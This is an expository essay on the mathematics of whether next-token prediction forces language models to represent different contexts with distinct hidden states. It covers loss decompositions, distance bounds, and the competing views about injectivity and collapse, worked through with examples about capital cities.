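# Does Next-Token Prediction Force Language Models to Represent Different Contexts Differently?

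## Contexts, predictions and three meanings of "distinct"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers train it to do this on a very large body of text. To make a prediction, the model computes vectors (lists of numbers) from the text so far. Two different passages may produce clearly different vectors, nearly identical vectors or, in principle, the same vector. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes the training task requires. The answer bears on what a model retains of its input, because if two passages produce the same vector, anything computed from that vector alone will be the same for both.

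### From text to hidden states

A language model operates on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or whitespace, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and its size varies between models. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The context is the sequence of tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Ordinary text supplies both the contexts and the tokens to be predicted. A chunk of five tokens yields four training examples, in which the model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on.

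Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes the computation step by step. The model looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token and, in the simplest version, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within a layer, the attention step combines information across positions. For each position, it scores every accessible position, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds the output of each step to the position's existing vector. A causal mask limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones, so the model can't use the token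 it is predicting.

A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, so a context produces one for each position at each layer. Pythia-70m, a small model, has six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). A context of five tokens therefore gives it 30 hidden states, or 15,360 numbers. The model computes its next prediction directly from only one of these hidden states, the one at the last position after the final layer.

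It matters whether a claim concerns that single state or the full grid. If two contexts differ in one token, that token's embedding enters the grid directly at its own position, so the grids differ almost automatically. Keeping contexts distinct in the last state is harder. Pythia-70m's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token contexts, and each has to end up as one vector of 512 numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) concentrates on the last position because earlier states affect the next token only by shaping the last state. Those earlier states do remain available to attention at later positions as the text continues. Below, "hidden state" means the state at the last position and final layer unless otherwise specified.

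### From a hidden state to probabilities

The output head turns this state into a next-token distribution, which lists the probability of every possible next token. The head is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the matrix by the state gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*). With only two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

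Once training ends, the head is a fixed function and the state is its only input. So two contexts with the same state get the same prediction, even if their words differ.

### Scoring a prediction

A model might give two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after a context where their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Four quantities describe how far off the model is or how much the error increases its loss.

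Training lowers a loss called cross-entropy. For each token that actually comes next, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.605, so confident mistakes produce large losses. In the example, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 0.916, or about 0.551.

A perfect model would also incur a loss here, because the next token really is uncertain. Predicting 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.325 on average, which is the entropy of the true distribution. The remaining 0.226 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p to the predicted distribution q:

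KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum runs over all tokens x. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If the true probabilities of two tokens were 0.6 and 0.4 and the model gave 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0.311.

Excess loss is the average of this divergence over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Suppose the data contain two equally common contexts, and the model's divergence is 0.226 on one and zero on the other. The excess loss is then half of 0.226, or 0.113. If the badly predicted context occurred one time in a thousand, the excess loss would be about 0.0002. The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising this average divergence. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) restates this standard result for language models.

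Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the example it is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) equivalently defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, such as "the next token is a city". The distance runs from 0 for equal distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

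None of these measures requires the model to remember the whole context. Chedid illustrates this with what amounts to a coin problem. Someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, and keeps tossing it. After two heads and one tail, in any order, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.68. A predictor can therefore discard the order of the tosses and keep only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Such a summary is predictively sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the context that bears on the next token.

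### Three contexts

Three short contexts will serve as examples throughout:

- A: "The capital of France is"
- B: "The capital of Italy is"
- C: "France's capital city is"

After A, most of the probability belongs on one token. USC's *token prediction exercise 2* (2026), a classroom handout, contrasts A with "The most important thing about education is", after which several tokens share the probability. A rough calculation can assume that only "Paris" and "Rome" can follow, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 after A, 0.02 and 0.98 after B, and 0.97 and 0.03 after C. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The total variation distance is 0.96 between A and B and 0.01 between A and C. The KL divergence is about 3.7 from A to B and 0.002 from A to C. A and B are predictively different contexts, meaning that their true next-token distributions differ. A and C are also predictively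 different, but only slightly.

With a tokenizer that splits off the "'s", all three contexts have five tokens and end in "is". The model therefore starts from the same vector at the last position in each context, because the token embedding and the position are the same. Any difference between the three final states must come from attention to the earlier tokens. In A and B, the hidden states at "The", "capital" and "of" are also identical in every layer, because the causal mask prevents "France" and "Italy" from affecting them.

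The text that follows A and C in the data is nearly alike, but a model's predictions can still differ sharply between two contexts that have the same right answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of fictional countries, all written as statements like A. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts tested, but "X's capital is" for only 3.9%. The fine-tuning data gave these facts in only one phrasing, so the gap is surely larger than for France, whose capital appears in every phrasing in ordinary text.

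### Three meanings of "distinct"

People who say that a model represents two contexts distinctly may mean that the two hidden states are unequal, that they are at least some minimum distance apart, or that something downstream can use the difference. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest meaning of "distinct" is inequality, which holds if two states differ in any coordinate by any amount. Two different contexts with exactly the same state form a collision, and a model is injective on a set of contexts if the set contains no collisions.

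A stronger meaning of "distinct" uses the separation margin of a set of contexts, which is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two of them. An injective model has a positive margin on any finite set, but the margin can be tiny. Its size also means little without a scale, because multiplying every final state by 1,000 and dividing every weight in the output head by 1,000 makes all distances a thousand times larger without changing any prediction.

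Usability depends on what uses the hidden state, which could be the output head, a later layer, or a separate program that researchers train to recover facts about the context. It also depends on how much the state varies for other reasons. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gives a model two different prompts followed by the same text and measures the difference between the hidden states at the same later position. Xiang then compares that difference with how much the states vary from one following text to another. How well a difference reveals the prompt may depend on its size relative to this variation, so a small difference can be more informative than a larger one.

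A toy example shows how two states can be distinct in one sense but not in the others. Let hidden states have two coordinates, and let the head compute the score for "Paris" as three times the first coordinate and the score for "Rome" as the second coordinate. The states (1, 2) and (1.00001, 2) are unequal, and the distance between them is ten times the 0.000001 that Nikolaou and colleagues used as the threshold for a collision in their experiments. But they are not distinct if we require a margin of, say, 0.01. The difference isn't usable either, at least for this head, which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7311 in both cases, to four decimal places. A program with exact arithmetic and very large weights could amplify the difference enough to make it visible, but rounding the coordinates to three decimals would remove it permanently.

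A large distance between two states doesn't guarantee that the model uses the difference either. The states (1, 2) and (2, 5) are more than 3 units apart, but the head returns the same prediction for both because the first score is 1 higher than the second in each case (3 and 2, then 6 and 5). Another program could easily use the difference. To find out whether the model itself relies on a difference, researchers can change the state and observe the output. Jang and colleagues did this by copying the state at the last position from one phrasing of a question into another.

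### What could keep contexts apart

A model might represent two contexts differently for three reasons. Reaching a low loss could require it, if a model that merged the contexts would have to predict worse. The architecture could produce it, if a transformer almost always maps different inputs to different points, whether or not it has been trained. Or it could depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower the loss. Many parameter settings can reach the same loss, and the optimiser may tend to find settings that spread contexts out, or ones that pull them together.

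Three views have grown up around these possibilities:

- Low loss forces apart contexts with different next-token distributions, because contexts that share a state must share a prediction. Zhang studies how the training objective shapes hidden states, and Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a related result about the situations in the world that a text reflects.
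- The architecture gives every context its own state whatever the loss, except at parameter settings so rare that a randomly initialised model has zero probability of landing on one, before or after training. This is the position of Nikolaou and colleagues.
- Training merges contexts that have the same continuation. This view extends to language the idea of neural collapse, which *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) describes in image classifiers: late in training, the vectors for all images of one class shrink towards a single point. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) takes up the idea for next-token prediction.

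Among the example contexts, the loss view concerns A and B, the merging view concerns A and C, and the architecture view concerns every pair.

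## The case that low loss forces different predictions apart

If A and B share a hidden state, they also share a prediction. But the next word should be "Paris" after A and "Rome" after B, so that prediction has to be badly wrong for at least one of them, which raises the loss. A model with low enough loss therefore can't give the two contexts the same hidden state.

This argument needs almost no assumptions to rule out exact collisions. Showing that the two states must also be some distance apart takes more work, because a head with large weights can turn a tiny difference between states into a large difference between predictions.

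### What a collision costs

Chedid works through a simple case. Two contexts occur equally often. After one of them the two possible next tokens have probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and after the other they have probabilities (0.1, 0.9). If a model maps both contexts to the same state, the best its head can do is to output the average, (0.5, 0.5). The KL divergence from the first true distribution to this average is

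0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

and by symmetry the second context costs the same. The excess loss is therefore 0.368 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. No head can avoid this cost, because the state no longer carries the difference between the contexts.

A poor head adds further loss. If it outputs (0.6, 0.4) instead of the best available prediction, (0.5, 0.5), the divergence falls to 0.226 on the first context but rises to 0.551 on the second, and the average is 0.388. This is 0.020 higher than the average for (0.5, 0.5), and the difference equals the KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4).

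The same split holds for any model and any data. Excess loss is always the sum of the information that the representation has lost and the error of the head. Chedid credits this decomposition to Silva and colleagues, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take a context c with true next-token distribution p, and let s be its hidden state. Let m be the average of the true distributions of all contexts that have the state s, with weights proportional to their frequencies, and let q be the head's output for s. For every token x,

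ln [p(x)/q(x)] = ln [p(x)/m(x)] + ln [m(x)/q(x)]

Multiplying by p(x) and summing over tokens turns the left side into KL(p‖q), the model's error on c. The first term on the right becomes KL(p‖m). The second still depends on p, but only as a weight on a logarithm that is the same for every context with the state s. Averaging over those contexts replaces p by m and leaves KL(m‖q). A final average over all states gives

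excess loss = average KL(p‖m) + average KL(m‖q)

The first term on the right measures how much the full context would still help predict the next token once the state is known. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call it the sufficiency deficit and write it as the entropy of the target given the representation minus its entropy given the whole input. It is zero exactly when the state is predictively sufficient. The other term is the head error.

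Neither term can be negative, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats means the state has lost at most 0.01 nats of the context's information about the next token. The proof applies to any model whose prediction depends on the context only through the state, including transformers, recurrent networks and lookup tables.

If example contexts A and B are equally common, giving them the same state raises the average loss across the two by 0.595 nats. This is close to the maximum for two equally common contexts, ln 2 or about 0.693 nats, which applies when their next-token distributions don't overlap. Merging A and C raises the loss by about 0.0005 nats, over a thousand times less.

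### The general form

Dalla Riva proved a more general result in April 2026, as Theorem 8 of *Task Ecologies*. The theorem concerns a finite set of "world states", meaning ways the world could be that affect what people write. In the paper's experiments, the world states are the languages a text might be in. An encoding assigns a code to each world state and may give several of them the same code. A decoder predicts the next token from the code and a context.

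Dalla Riva shows that the best loss available with a given encoding equals the unavoidable entropy plus an excess. For each context, the excess is

Σ π(x) JS(x)

where the sum runs over codes x, π(x) is the total probability of the world states that share code x, and JS(x) is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions. To compute a Jensen–Shannon divergence, one averages the distributions and then takes the mean KL divergence from each distribution to that average. Chedid's figure of 0.368 is a Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights. Averaging the sum over the training contexts gives the total excess.

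The Jensen–Shannon divergence of a group is zero only when all its distributions are identical. The excess is therefore zero if and only if world states with the same code lead to the same next-token distribution after essentially every training context.

As it stands, the theorem doesn't apply to hidden states. Dalla Riva's decoder always has access to the full context, and the encoding compresses only the state of the world. In a language model, the context has to pass through the hidden state. Dalla Riva defines the encoding by the model's behaviour rather than its hidden states. Two world states share a code if the model makes the same predictions when given text about either one.

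The theorem still applies to language models if contexts take the place of world states, the theorem's own context variable is held constant, and the encoding is the map from contexts to hidden states. It requires a finite set whose members all have positive probability. Contexts up to some maximum length meet this requirement once those that never occur are left out. Dalla Riva's decoder may be any function, whereas a real head is a linear map followed by softmax, but this restriction can only add head error. A language model's excess loss is therefore at least the sum of π(s) JS(s) over its hidden states s, and it can be zero only if contexts that share a state also share a next-token distribution.

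In this form, the theorem also applies to larger groups. If A, B and C are equally common, giving all three the same state adds 0.533 nats to their average loss. Giving A and C one state and B another adds only about 0.0003 nats, so nearly all of the increase comes from grouping B with the others.

Merging contexts raises a model's overall loss by these amounts multiplied by how often the merged contexts occur. Suppose A and B each make up one context in a thousand. Merging them then adds at least 0.002 × 0.595, or about 0.0012 nats, and adding more contexts to the group can't reduce that amount. Any model with an excess loss below this threshold must keep A and B apart. The threshold is lower for rarer contexts, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) found that nearly all contexts in batches of web text were unique.

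Dalla Riva also concludes that if every model in a family merges some pair that the training contexts separate, perhaps because the models are too small, the best loss in that family stays strictly above the entropy floor. The result describes what the best models must look like, but Dalla Riva notes that it does not show that training will find them.

The paper also tests the formula on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with languages as the world states. The measured excess matched the Jensen–Shannon term exactly, but the two quantities are mathematically identical, so the match is more a check on the calculation than evidence about trained models. More informatively, the number of groups that had to stay separate rose from one to two, three and then five as Dalla Riva widened the range of prediction tasks. A wider range of tasks can split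 a group of world states but can never force two groups to merge.

### From unequal states to a minimum distance

The argument so far allows a model whose states for A and B first differ in the tenth decimal place. To predict well, such a model would need enormous weights in its head to turn that tiny difference into the gap between "Paris" and "Rome". So if a model predicts well and its head's weights are limited, the two states must be at least some minimum distance apart. The bound below follows from standard inequalities and is not a theorem from any of the works named here.

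Let p₁ and p₂ be the true next-token distributions of two contexts, q₁ and q₂ the model's predictions, and h₁ and h₂ the hidden states. Let the model's errors on the two contexts be ε₁ = KL(p₁‖q₁) and ε₂ = KL(p₂‖q₂). Let R be the largest distance between any two rows of the output head, and let TV denote total variation distance.

Pinsker's inequality limits how far a prediction can be from the truth when its KL divergence is small:

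TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

So q₁ is within √(ε₁/2) of p₁, and q₂ is within √(ε₂/2) of p₂. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from p₁ to p₂ can't exceed the length of a detour through q₁ and q₂. Together these give

TV(q₁, q₂) ≥ TV(p₁, p₂) − √(ε₁/2) − √(ε₂/2)

In words, if the true distributions are far apart and both predictions are accurate, the predictions must be far apart too.

The remaining step relates the distance between predictions to the distance between states. Moving from h₂ to h₁ changes each token's score by the dot product of that token's row with h₁ − h₂. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so only the differences between these changes affect the prediction, and each difference is at most R‖h₁ − h₂‖.

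Now imagine making the change gradually while tracking the probability P of some set of tokens, such as all city names. P changes at a rate of P(1 − P) times a gap, namely the average score change inside the set minus the average outside it. P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4 and the gap is never more than R‖h₁ − h₂‖. No set's probability can therefore change by more than R‖h₁ − h₂‖/4, and the largest such change is TV(q₁, q₂). Combining this with the previous inequality gives

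‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≥ (4/R) [TV(p₁, p₂) − √(ε₁/2) − √(ε₂/2)]

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function can magnify a change in its input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the change in softmax's probabilities is at most half the change in the scores when the same norm measures both. This doesn't lead directly to 4/R, because the norm that matches total variation distance adds up the changes over the whole vocabulary, so 50,000 tiny score changes would count as one large change. The range of the score changes, which is the largest minus the smallest, is a better measure here. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) contains the slightly sharper bound that the total variation distance is at most tanh(H/4), where H is this range.

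The true distributions for Chedid's two contexts have a total variation distance of 0.8. Suppose the model's error on each is 0.02 nats and R is 2. Each error reduces the total variation distance by up to √0.01, or 0.1, which leaves at least 0.6. Multiplying by 4/R, which is 2, gives a minimum distance of 1.2. The tanh version raises this to 1.39. With only two tokens, we can solve for the true minimum directly. It is about 1.58, so the simple bound is about 24% below it.

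The bound also agrees with the earlier result on collisions. If the two states are identical and the errors are equal, each error must be at least half the square of the total variation distance. For Chedid's contexts, this lower bound is 0.32 nats, slightly below the exact minimum of 0.368 nats.

With the same errors and the same head, A and B must be at least 1.52 apart. For A and C, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which doesn't constrain their distance. Their true distributions differ by only 0.01, so the bound could separate them only if the model's errors were below 0.00005 nats on both contexts.

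The minimum distance depends on R as well as on the errors. Scaling the states up and the head down to match changes no prediction, but it shrinks R and so raises the minimum distance. The bound therefore limits distance only relative to the scale of the head. That scale can change during training, and in the setting of *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024), the loss approaches its floor only as the weights grow without limit.

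The errors in the bound belong to two particular contexts, while training controls an average over all of them. A version for averages follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Tavakoli and Bose combine it with Pinsker's inequality in the same way. For two contexts drawn independently at random from the data, the expected distance between the states is at least

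(4/R) [average TV(p₁, p₂) − √(2ε)]

where ε is now the model's overall excess loss. If ε is 0.02, the average total variation distance is 0.8 and R is 2, the states are again at least 1.2 apart on average. This holds no matter how rare each individual context is. The price is that it guarantees nothing about any particular pair, so a model could satisfy it and still merge A with B.

### A parallel result for tokens

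A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's row in the head, so rows and states play symmetrical roles. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) examines what accurate prediction implies about the distances between the rows, which the paper calls token embeddings.

A model that predicts tokens from contexts also implies, by Bayes' rule, a distribution over the contexts in which a given token occurs. Wang compares the distributions P and Q for two tokens using the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of half the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all contexts and ranges from 0 to 1. "Paris" and "Rome" often follow similar phrases that name different countries, so the distance between their distributions would be well above zero.

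Let H now be the Hellinger distance for two tokens, D the distance between their embeddings, ε the excess loss and f the frequency of the rarer token. Wang proves that

H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/f)

H ≥ √(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/f)

The first inequality implies that tokens that occur in very different contexts must have embeddings that are far apart, and the second implies that tokens that occur in nearly the same contexts must have embeddings that are close together. If the excess loss is zero, two tokens have the same embedding if and only if they have the same distribution of contexts.

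The constants b and B come from an assumption about curvature. For any embedding, the model defines a distribution over contexts that gives more probability to contexts whose hidden states have a larger dot product with that embedding. The logarithm of this distribution's normalising constant is a function of the embedding, and Wang assumes that its curvature is between b² and B² in every direction along which token embeddings differ. The curvature in each direction equals the variance of the hidden states in that direction, so the assumption is that the states vary neither too much nor too little.

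Bounded hidden states are enough to satisfy the upper limit, which plays the same role as R in the bound for contexts. The lower limit is harder to satisfy. Wang calls it the important condition and assumes that the trained model satisfies it. Without it, two tokens could occur in identical contexts and still have distant embeddings, as long as those embeddings differed only in a direction that the hidden states never use. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that training spreads hidden states out, because its second half assumes some spread.

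The error term √(ε/f) also seriously limits the theorem. Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, so both inequalities hold trivially once the excess loss reaches the frequency of the rarer token. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, they hold trivially for any token that makes up less than 2% of the text, which is almost the entire vocabulary. Wang acknowledges that the bounds are unreliable for rare tokens.

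The pattern may still hold more widely than the theorem guarantees. In a simulation, Wang trained a model on artificial text whose tokens belonged to 16 hidden semantic groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between two groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts.

### What low loss leaves open

When two contexts have the same true next-token distribution, merging them does not raise the loss, and neither does keeping them apart. The minimum distance between them is therefore zero. In the coin problem, a model that encodes the order of the tosses can reach the same loss as one that encodes only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Dalla Riva shows that the simplest encoding with zero excess loss merges all the contexts it can, but whether training favours simple encodings is a separate question.

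The head's linear form does remove some of this freedom. If two states h₁ and h₂ produce exactly the same prediction, h₁ − h₂ must be perpendicular to every difference between two rows of the head. When those row differences span the whole space of hidden states, h₁ and h₂ must be equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) include this requirement in their diversity condition in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They expect GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to meet the condition easily, because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than the dimension of its states. In a model that meets the condition, two contexts with exactly equal predictions have the same final state.

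Two states can be far apart even when their predictions are nearly equal. For example, suppose a head with three tokens and two-dimensional states has the rows (1, 0) for "Paris", (−1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Oslo". The states (2, −8) and (2, −18) are 10 units apart. Only the score for "Oslo" differs between them, and "Oslo" is already so unlikely that lowering its score further barely affects the distribution. The total variation distance between the two predictions is about 0.000045. R is 2 in this example, so the bound would require a distance of only 0.00009. A and C could be this far apart, or almost at the same point, in models with practically the same loss.

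Nielsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing pairs of models. If two models make exactly the same predictions and meet the diversity condition, an invertible linear map turns the hidden states of one into those of the other. Contexts that share a hidden state in one model therefore share one in the other, although the distances between different states may change. This guarantee does not hold when the predictions match only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close while their states stay far from any linear relation. They rearrange the rows of the head and then lengthen them, so that both models become nearly certain of the same token. They also found strongly dissimilar representations in some image classifiers trained to similar performance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

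The loss formula does not determine the position of A relative to C. For one training example, cross-entropy is minus the score of the token that came next, plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens. Lowering the first part moves the state towards the row of the correct token. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) interpret the second part as an anti-collapse term, which keeps a model from giving every input the same vector. Both A and C are usually followed by "Paris", so training moves both states towards the same row. But neither part of the formula contains the distance between the two states, and how close they end up depends on where each stops.

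## What that argument assumes, and where it gives little

Contexts that share a state always share a prediction, and the decomposition Chedid uses gives the exact increase in loss that results. But that increase can be too small to affect training, and the minimum distance between states depends on quantities that the loss doesn't determine.

### Average loss and individual contexts

Training lowers the average error over contexts. A model with an excess loss of 0.02 nats might be off by 0.02 nats on every context, or it might be perfect on 99% of them and off by 2 nats on the rest.

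Markov's inequality limits the share of contexts that can have large errors. Each error is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. If the excess loss, which is the average error, is ε, then at most a share ε/t of contexts can have errors of t or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above ε. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, at most 10% of contexts can have an error of 0.2 nats or more.

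For two contexts whose true distributions have a total variation distance of d, the distance bound is positive whenever both errors are below d²/2. By Markov's inequality, contexts with larger errors make up at most 2ε/d² of the data. For a pair as different as A and B, d is 0.96 and the threshold is 0.46 nats. If ε is 0.02, at most 4.3% of contexts exceed that threshold, and any two contexts this different among the rest must have different states. For pairs with a d of 0.5, the limit rises to 16%. At 0.2 it reaches 100%, so the inequality no longer guarantees that any context has a small enough error.

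These percentages weight each context by how often it occurs. Rare contexts far outnumber common ones, so the 4.3% could include most of the distinct contexts in the data.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows ε for real text. A model's measured loss is the entropy of the text plus the excess loss, and we can observe only the sum. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how loss on web text changed with context length for four models that were openly available or that they had trained themselves. The loss per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. This agreement might mean that they are close to the true entropy, but all four are decoder-only transformers, so they could be missing the same regularities.

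The argument for separation needs an upper limit on a model's excess loss, but comparing models can give only a lower limit. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's, the worse model has an excess loss of at least 0.1 nats. Researchers can calculate the excess exactly only when they know the distribution the text was drawn from, as they do when they generate the text themselves.

The errors are probably uneven in practice, too. Scheibner and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its loss settled quickly for short contexts but improved much more slowly for long ones.

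### Rare contexts

Suppose that two contexts each have a probability of 10⁻¹². Merging them can raise the loss by at most 2 × 10⁻¹² × ln 2, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² nats, even if their next-token distributions don't overlap. Each context would still appear about nine times in the training data of Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens.

Most long contexts are extremely rare. At a loss of 2 nats per token, which is typical of small current models, a 100-token passage has a probability of around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. A model could give any one pair of such passages the same representation without measurably changing its loss.

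The finite size of the training set makes this worse. Dalla Riva proves that, under certain assumptions, a model with near-optimal training loss makes no mergers that increase the loss, provided it has enough training examples. The number that guarantees this grows with the inverse square of the smallest increase any such merger would cause. For an increase of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² nats, the guarantee would need more than 10²³ examples. Dalla Riva calls the result "mainly conceptual".

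A defender of the loss view can reply that a network processes all contexts with the same weights, so a change that erased the country from A and B would probably erase it from many other contexts as well. The increases in loss from these mergers add up. A hundred million pairs like A and B, with a probability of 10⁻¹² for each context, make up 0.02% of the data, and merging the two contexts in every pair would raise the loss by about 0.00012 nats. If the state didn't encode the country at all, so that contexts about 190 countries became indistinguishable, the increase could approach ln 190, or 5.2 nats, for each of these contexts and 0.001 nats overall. That is a billion times the increase from a single merger, although still a small part of a typical loss.

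Wang's theorem about token embeddings relies on pooling of this kind, since a token draws on every context in which it occurs.

I find... 

An opening like this one shows that the writer is using the first person. That feature affects the choice between words such as "my" and "her" in a huge number of passages, so a model that erased it would make worse predictions in many of them. The pooling therefore protects this feature, but it doesn't protect a detail that affects the next token in only one document, such as a minor character's nickname.

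The reply also adds an assumption about the network to an argument that was only about the loss. A lookup table with a separate entry for each context could merge the entries for A and B without changing the others. A transformer probably can't merge A and B without affecting other contexts, but no theorem discussed so far rules it out.

### Putting a price on distinctions

Low loss permits mergers that cost little, but it doesn't reward them. Dalla Riva examines what happens if something does. The modified objective is the loss plus β times the entropy of the codes, so that an encoding pays for every distinction it keeps. Take a group of contexts that could be split in two, with a share λ of the group's probability in one part. Splitting the group improves the objective only if

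JS > β h(λ), where h(λ) = −λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ)

Here JS is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two parts, which is the loss that the split saves.

If A and B are equally common, JS is 0.595 and h is 0.693, so keeping them apart is better than merging them when β is below 0.86. For A and C, the threshold is about 0.0007. When β is between these two values, the best encoding merges the two phrasings about France and keeps France apart from Italy.

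The pair's total probability doesn't appear in the condition, because it multiplies the benefit and the drawback of merging equally. Under this kind of pressure, a rare pair is therefore no more likely to merge than a common one. Unequal frequencies within the pair have only a moderate effect. If A were 99 times as common as B, the threshold would fall from 0.86 to 0.63.

Dalla Riva tested the formula on translations of Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, treating languages as contexts. He calculated exactly how the best grouping of languages changed as β increased, then compared each change with the predicted threshold. All the changes matched for Dante, and all but one matched for the *Manifesto*. A mismatch is possible because the formula considers only one split or merger at a time.

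These calculations were about ideal encodings and did not require a network to learn them. Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training follows this objective, or that weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights slightly at each training step, has the same effect.

### The scale of the head

The minimum distance between two states is inversely proportional to R, the largest distance between two rows of the head. For A and B, the minimum is 1.52 when R is 2 but only 0.0152 when R is 200. Low loss forces a difference in scores, so R‖h₁ − h₂‖ must be at least 3.04 in both cases.

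Two hidden states can be far enough apart to satisfy the bound and still look nearly identical by other measures. A common one is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. Two states of length 20 that are 1.52 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

Dalla Riva acknowledges a similar limit. The theory determines which inputs an optimal encoding must distinguish, but not how far apart the encoding places them. Dalla Riva derives distances only for a simplified case with linear encoders and normally distributed tasks.

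### Similar predictions from different arrangements

Nielsen and colleagues' construction of models with similar predictions but dissimilar states also depends on the scale of the head. A small version needs only two dimensions and four tokens.

Suppose the four rows of the head have length ρ and lie on a circle, with "Paris" at 0°, "Rome" at 90°, "Oslo" at 180° and "Lima" at 270°. Each context has a state of length 1 that points towards the row of its correct token. We can build a second model by swapping the rows for "Rome" and "Oslo" and moving the states of the Rome and Oslo contexts with them.

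Both models give the correct token a score of ρ, the two neighbouring tokens a score of 0 and the opposite token a score of −ρ. They differ only in which wrong token is the opposite one. When ρ is 3, the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.129 nats. When ρ is 10, both models give the correct token nearly all the probability, so the divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, and it tends to zero as ρ grows.

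The states stay fixed throughout. The Paris and Oslo states point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second.

Nielsen and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions, provided there are more tokens than dimensions. When they lengthened the rows from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of states, which is 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

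This is consistent with the lower bound on distance, because the bound compares two contexts within one model, while the proof compares the arrangement of all contexts across two models. In the example, the Paris and Oslo states are 2 units apart in the first model and 1.41 in the second. With ρ at 10, R is 20, so the bound is at most 0.2, and both models satisfy it easily. Low loss keeps the Paris and Oslo states distinct, but it doesn't determine whether they are on opposite sides of the circle or next to each other.

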